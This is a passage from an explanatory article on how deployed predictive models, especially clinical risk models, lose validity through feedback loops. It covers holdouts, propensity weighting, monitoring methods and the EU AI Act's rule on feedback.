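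Good calibration after deployment can therefore mean that a model has not improved outcomes. If the model was calibrated before deployment and still is, patients at each level of predicted risk have the same average outcomes as before. A model meant to prevent complications has then prevented none, unless some other change has cancelled its effect.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, measured the damage from retraining in simulations based on the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. Their main variable was the effective intervention rate, the share of correctly predicted events that staff act on and prevent. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a mortality model on one period, and relabeled some predicted deaths in the next period as survivals before retraining.

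With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly doesn't flag, fell from 44% to 27%, a relative loss of 39%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the published study.

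The loss is surprisingly large given how few labels the interventions change. The model's target was to catch 90% of deaths, so preventing 5% of those changes only 4.5% of the death labels. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 60% to 48% at an intervention rate of 5% and to 41% at a rate of 50%, so raising the intervention rate tenfold less than doubled the loss. The simulation also had 1% of the patients correctly rated as safe die, to represent neglect. If a tenth of patients die, this adds about as many changed labels as the lowest intervention rate does. Specificity also fluctuated widely between periods, so the 39% figure probably isn't typical.

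A model can also damage another model's data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later trained a mortality model. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. At an intervention rate of 50%, the kidney model prevented 185 of these deaths, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. A team that inherits such records may not know the kidney model existed. When a hospital used both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, ACP Internist reports.

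The researchers tried to correct for this by adding a feature that records whether staff acted on a prediction, and by dropping the patients for whom they did. Neither correction fully restored performance, and in the kidney example neither made a noticeable difference at high intervention rates. Both also require the hospital to know which predictions staff acted on. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid therefore recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people whom predictions affect.

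Evidence from a deployed model suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on medical wards at a Toronto hospital since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation. At the setting closest to what they observed, an effective intervention rate of 10%, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, compared with a loss of almost 10% in Vaid's simulation at half that rate. However, the changes added up, and at 2% each, five retrainings would also lower the AUC by nearly 10%.

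Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to drop patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, because the alert may have changed their outcomes. This also removes patients who would have stayed well without an alert, so the remaining records can exaggerate the risk. Adam's team instead dropped every patient the model had flagged, which came closest to removing only the false labels. In their data, though, dropping these patients improved the AUC even without feedback, so the result may not hold at other hospitals.

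### Randomised holdouts

A holdout gives the most direct evidence of a model's influence. The hospital could calculate a score for every patient but hide the scores of a randomly chosen group, whom staff would treat as they did before the model. If 30% of the high-risk patients with hidden scores have complications and only 15% of those with visible scores do, the predictions are correct and the treatment works. If the rate is 15% in both groups, the model does overestimate the risk.

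A holdout also works at a stable point, because it compares two groups in the same month. A recession affects both, so any difference beyond chance must come from the model or the decisions based on it. In the lending example, 70% of a holdout of risky applicants who pay the standard interest rate would default, compared with 75% of the rest.

To detect a difference d from a rate p with 80% probability, using a test at the 5% level, each group needs about

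n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

cases. For a change of two percentage points from a rate of 10%, this gives 16 × 0.09/0.0004 = 3,600 cases per group. (The exact number is closer to 3,200 for a fall and 3,800 for a rise.)

| Change from a rate of 10% | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 580 |
| 2 points | 3,600 |
| 1 point | 14,400 |
| 0.5 points | 57,600 |

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer cases. The hospital whose treatment halves a 30% risk needs about 125 patients per group. The groups can also differ in size. An organisation that holds out 5% of its cases can detect the two-point change with about 1,900 held-out cases, but it needs 38,000 cases in total.

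The model may still influence the holdout indirectly. Nurses may learn from the alerts which symptoms are dangerous and watch for them in every patient, and viewers without personal recommendations still find videos that the recommender made popular. The hospital can reduce the problem by randomising whole wards, but patients on a ward resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required number of patients rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. Detecting the two-point change then requires almost 11,000 patients per group.

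### Testing other policies with logged propensities

An organisation can learn more from randomisation if it records the probability with which it chose each action, called the propensity. Suppose a hospital has too few places in a follow-up programme and assigns them by lottery, with an 80% chance for high-risk patients and a 20% chance for low-risk ones. Without the programme, 30% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients would return to hospital within a month. The programme halves both rates.

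| Group | Patients | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, in the programme | 800 | 120 |
| High risk, not in the programme | 200 | 60 |
| Low risk, in the programme | 200 | 10 |
| Low risk, not in the programme | 800 | 80 |

In the raw totals, 13% of patients in the programme are readmitted and 14% of the others are, which understates the programme's effect because it mostly takes high-risk patients. Dividing each count by its propensity removes this distortion. Among the 2,000 patients, the expected number of readmissions would be 60/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 400 (20%) if nobody had been in the programme, and 120/0.8 + 10/0.2 = 200 (10%) if everyone had.

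The hospital can use the same records to evaluate a policy it has never tried. If it admitted all high-risk patients and no low-risk ones, it should expect 120/0.8 + 80/0.8 = 250 readmissions, or 12.5%. As with the lender's rejected applicants, weighting can't evaluate an untried policy like this one from records made under a fixed threshold.

### Including the treatment in the monitor

When treatment isn't random, a monitor can still account for it by checking the complication rate separately for treated and untreated patients with the same features, rather than checking whether 30% of all patients with a predicted risk of 30% have complications. This matters when clinicians come to trust a model, as the numbers below illustrate.

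| Period | Share treated | Complications, treated | Complications, untreated | Complications, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 20% | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Clinicians trust the model more | 80% | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| The same, with sicker patients | 80% | 18% | 36% | 21.6% |

A monitor of the overall rate would raise an alarm between the first and second rows, even though the model's predictions are still right for untreated patients. In the third row, the overall rate is lower than at deployment, although the risk has risen by a fifth in both groups. A cumulative-sum detector like the one in the last section, applied to the errors within each group, would not respond to the change in trust but could detect the change in risk.

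This method needs an assumption about how clinicians choose whom to treat. The simplest is that the records include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If clinicians are more likely to treat patients who look pale, and the records don't mention it, the untreated group will be healthier than its recorded features suggest. The monitor still works if this bias stays constant, because a constant bias doesn't look like a change. But the bias may change as clinicians come to trust the alerts. Once they treat nearly everyone with an alert, the few they leave out may be the patients who look especially well.

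The timing of treatment can also bias monitoring. Suppose 160 of 1,000 discharged patients return within 30 days, 40 of them before day 5, and a follow-up visit on day 5 has no effect. Half of the 960 patients still at home attend the visit, and 60 of these 480 (12.5%) return later. The other 520 include the 40 who returned early, so 100 of them (19%) are readmitted. The visit therefore seems to prevent a third of readmissions. The hospital can avoid this error by counting readmissions from day 5 for both groups.

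### Estimating the strength of feedback

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate the strength of feedback if his theory of stable signals holds. In that theory, each unpenalised refit equals a stable signal s plus β times the previous prediction. The signal cancels when we subtract one refit from the next, which leaves

β = (f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)

Suppose a video site predicts a watch time of 10 minutes for a video, then 14 after one refit and 16 after another. The prediction rises by 4 and then by 2, so β = 2/4 = 0.5. The signal is s = 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the fixed point is 9/(1 − 0.5) = 18 minutes. The site could deploy this prediction at once instead of refitting through 17, 17.5 and so on. Half of the 18 minutes comes from the site's own influence.

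If the site uses a penalty δ on large predictions, it must multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get β. With δ = 0.2, the same three predictions give β = 0.6 and a signal of 10.8. Penalised retraining still settles at 18, but the stable point without a penalty would be 10.8/0.4 = 27.

The estimate fails if the outside world changes between refits. Suppose the model has no influence, and a video's average watch time rises to 14 minutes and then to 16 because its subject is in the news. The predictions are again 10, 14 and 16, and the formula again gives a feedback strength of 0.5, although the true value is zero. Hardt's theory allows for such changes, but the formula then has an extra term for the change in the signal, which the site can't separate from feedback without further assumptions.

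Noise is another problem. If each refit has a random error of half a minute, the estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18. Averaging over many videos reduces this error while the predictions are still moving. At the stable point, however, all remaining changes are noise, and if the errors are independent, the formula gives about −0.25 for a true strength of 0.5, no matter how many videos the site includes.

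A small experiment, which is another form of holdout, avoids both problems. Once the predictions have settled at 18 minutes, the site could add 2 minutes to the predictions for a random half of similar videos. Suppose outside events also raise every watch time by 1 minute. The next refit gives 20 minutes for the altered videos and 19 for the others. Dividing the 1-minute difference by the 2 minutes added gives β = 0.5. Outside drift cancels because it affects both halves equally.

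### Coverage and diversity as warnings

Some simple measures can show that a system is losing the evidence it needs to correct itself. A lender can count the segments in which it has made no loans for a year, and a recommender can track how many items it shows. If the organisation records propensities, it can also calculate the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights)

where each weight is the inverse of a propensity. In the follow-up programme, the 1,000 patients without a place are worth about 640 equally weighted ones. If the hospital raised the high-risk patients' chance of a place to 98% and lowered the low-risk patients' chance to 2%, it would still have 1,000 patients without a place, but they would be worth only about 78. The hospital would then know very little about how high-risk patients fare without the programme.

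These measures are best for deciding where to run a small experiment, because they can't prove whether the model is right. A correct model can produce a low value, since a segment that the lender closed may really consist of bad risks, and a good treatment policy should leave few high-risk patients untreated. A model can also be wrong despite a healthy value, as happened with the diffusion models whose variance grew under feedback.

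### The cost of a holdout and its substitutes

A holdout can deprive people of a benefit. In the hospital example, a holdout of 125 high-risk patients would have about 19 complications that the treatment could have prevented. A holdout is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps than after a trial has shown that it does. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised predictions, because clinicians may stop trusting a model that gives different results for two similar patients. Hiding the score from some patients' doctors avoids that inconsistency but doesn't resolve the ethical objection.

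For a video site, the harm from a holdout is mostly commercial. If people in a 5% holdout watch 10% less, the site loses 0.5% of its total watch time. It can limit the loss by ending the holdout after a few months, but then it can't measure slower effects, such as a gradual change in tastes.

Several alternatives withhold less:

- A hospital that can't introduce a model everywhere at once can choose the order of the wards at random. Wards still waiting serve as the comparison, and every ward eventually gets the model. The comparison ends with the rollout, so it can't monitor later changes.
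- It can randomise only patients whose scores are close to the treatment threshold, where the benefit is most uncertain. The result may not apply to patients at much higher risk.
- If staff strictly follow the threshold, the hospital doesn't need to randomise. In the earlier example, complications would fall from about 20% just below the threshold to about 10% just above it. Patients on either side are almost alike, so the drop measures the effect of treatment, again only near the threshold.
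- If a trial has already shown that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital can double the observed rate among treated patients and compare the result with the prediction. This will be wrong if the treatment works less well in ordinary care than in the trial.

Surveys and chart reviews, like those done for CHARTwatch, are cheaper still. They can show whether staff changed a patient's care after an alert, but someone has to judge whether the patient would have deteriorated without that change.

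### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures.

The duty doesn't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

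The article doesn't prescribe holdouts or any other method, and its scope is somewhat unclear. A credit model that updates itself after every repayment clearly continues to learn. It's less clear whether a model that engineers refit and release again each quarter does, even though the feedback can be just as strong. The wording also concerns biased outputs, whereas in the hospital example the first model's predictions were correct, and the harm began when the hospital retrained on the outcomes of patients it had successfully treated.
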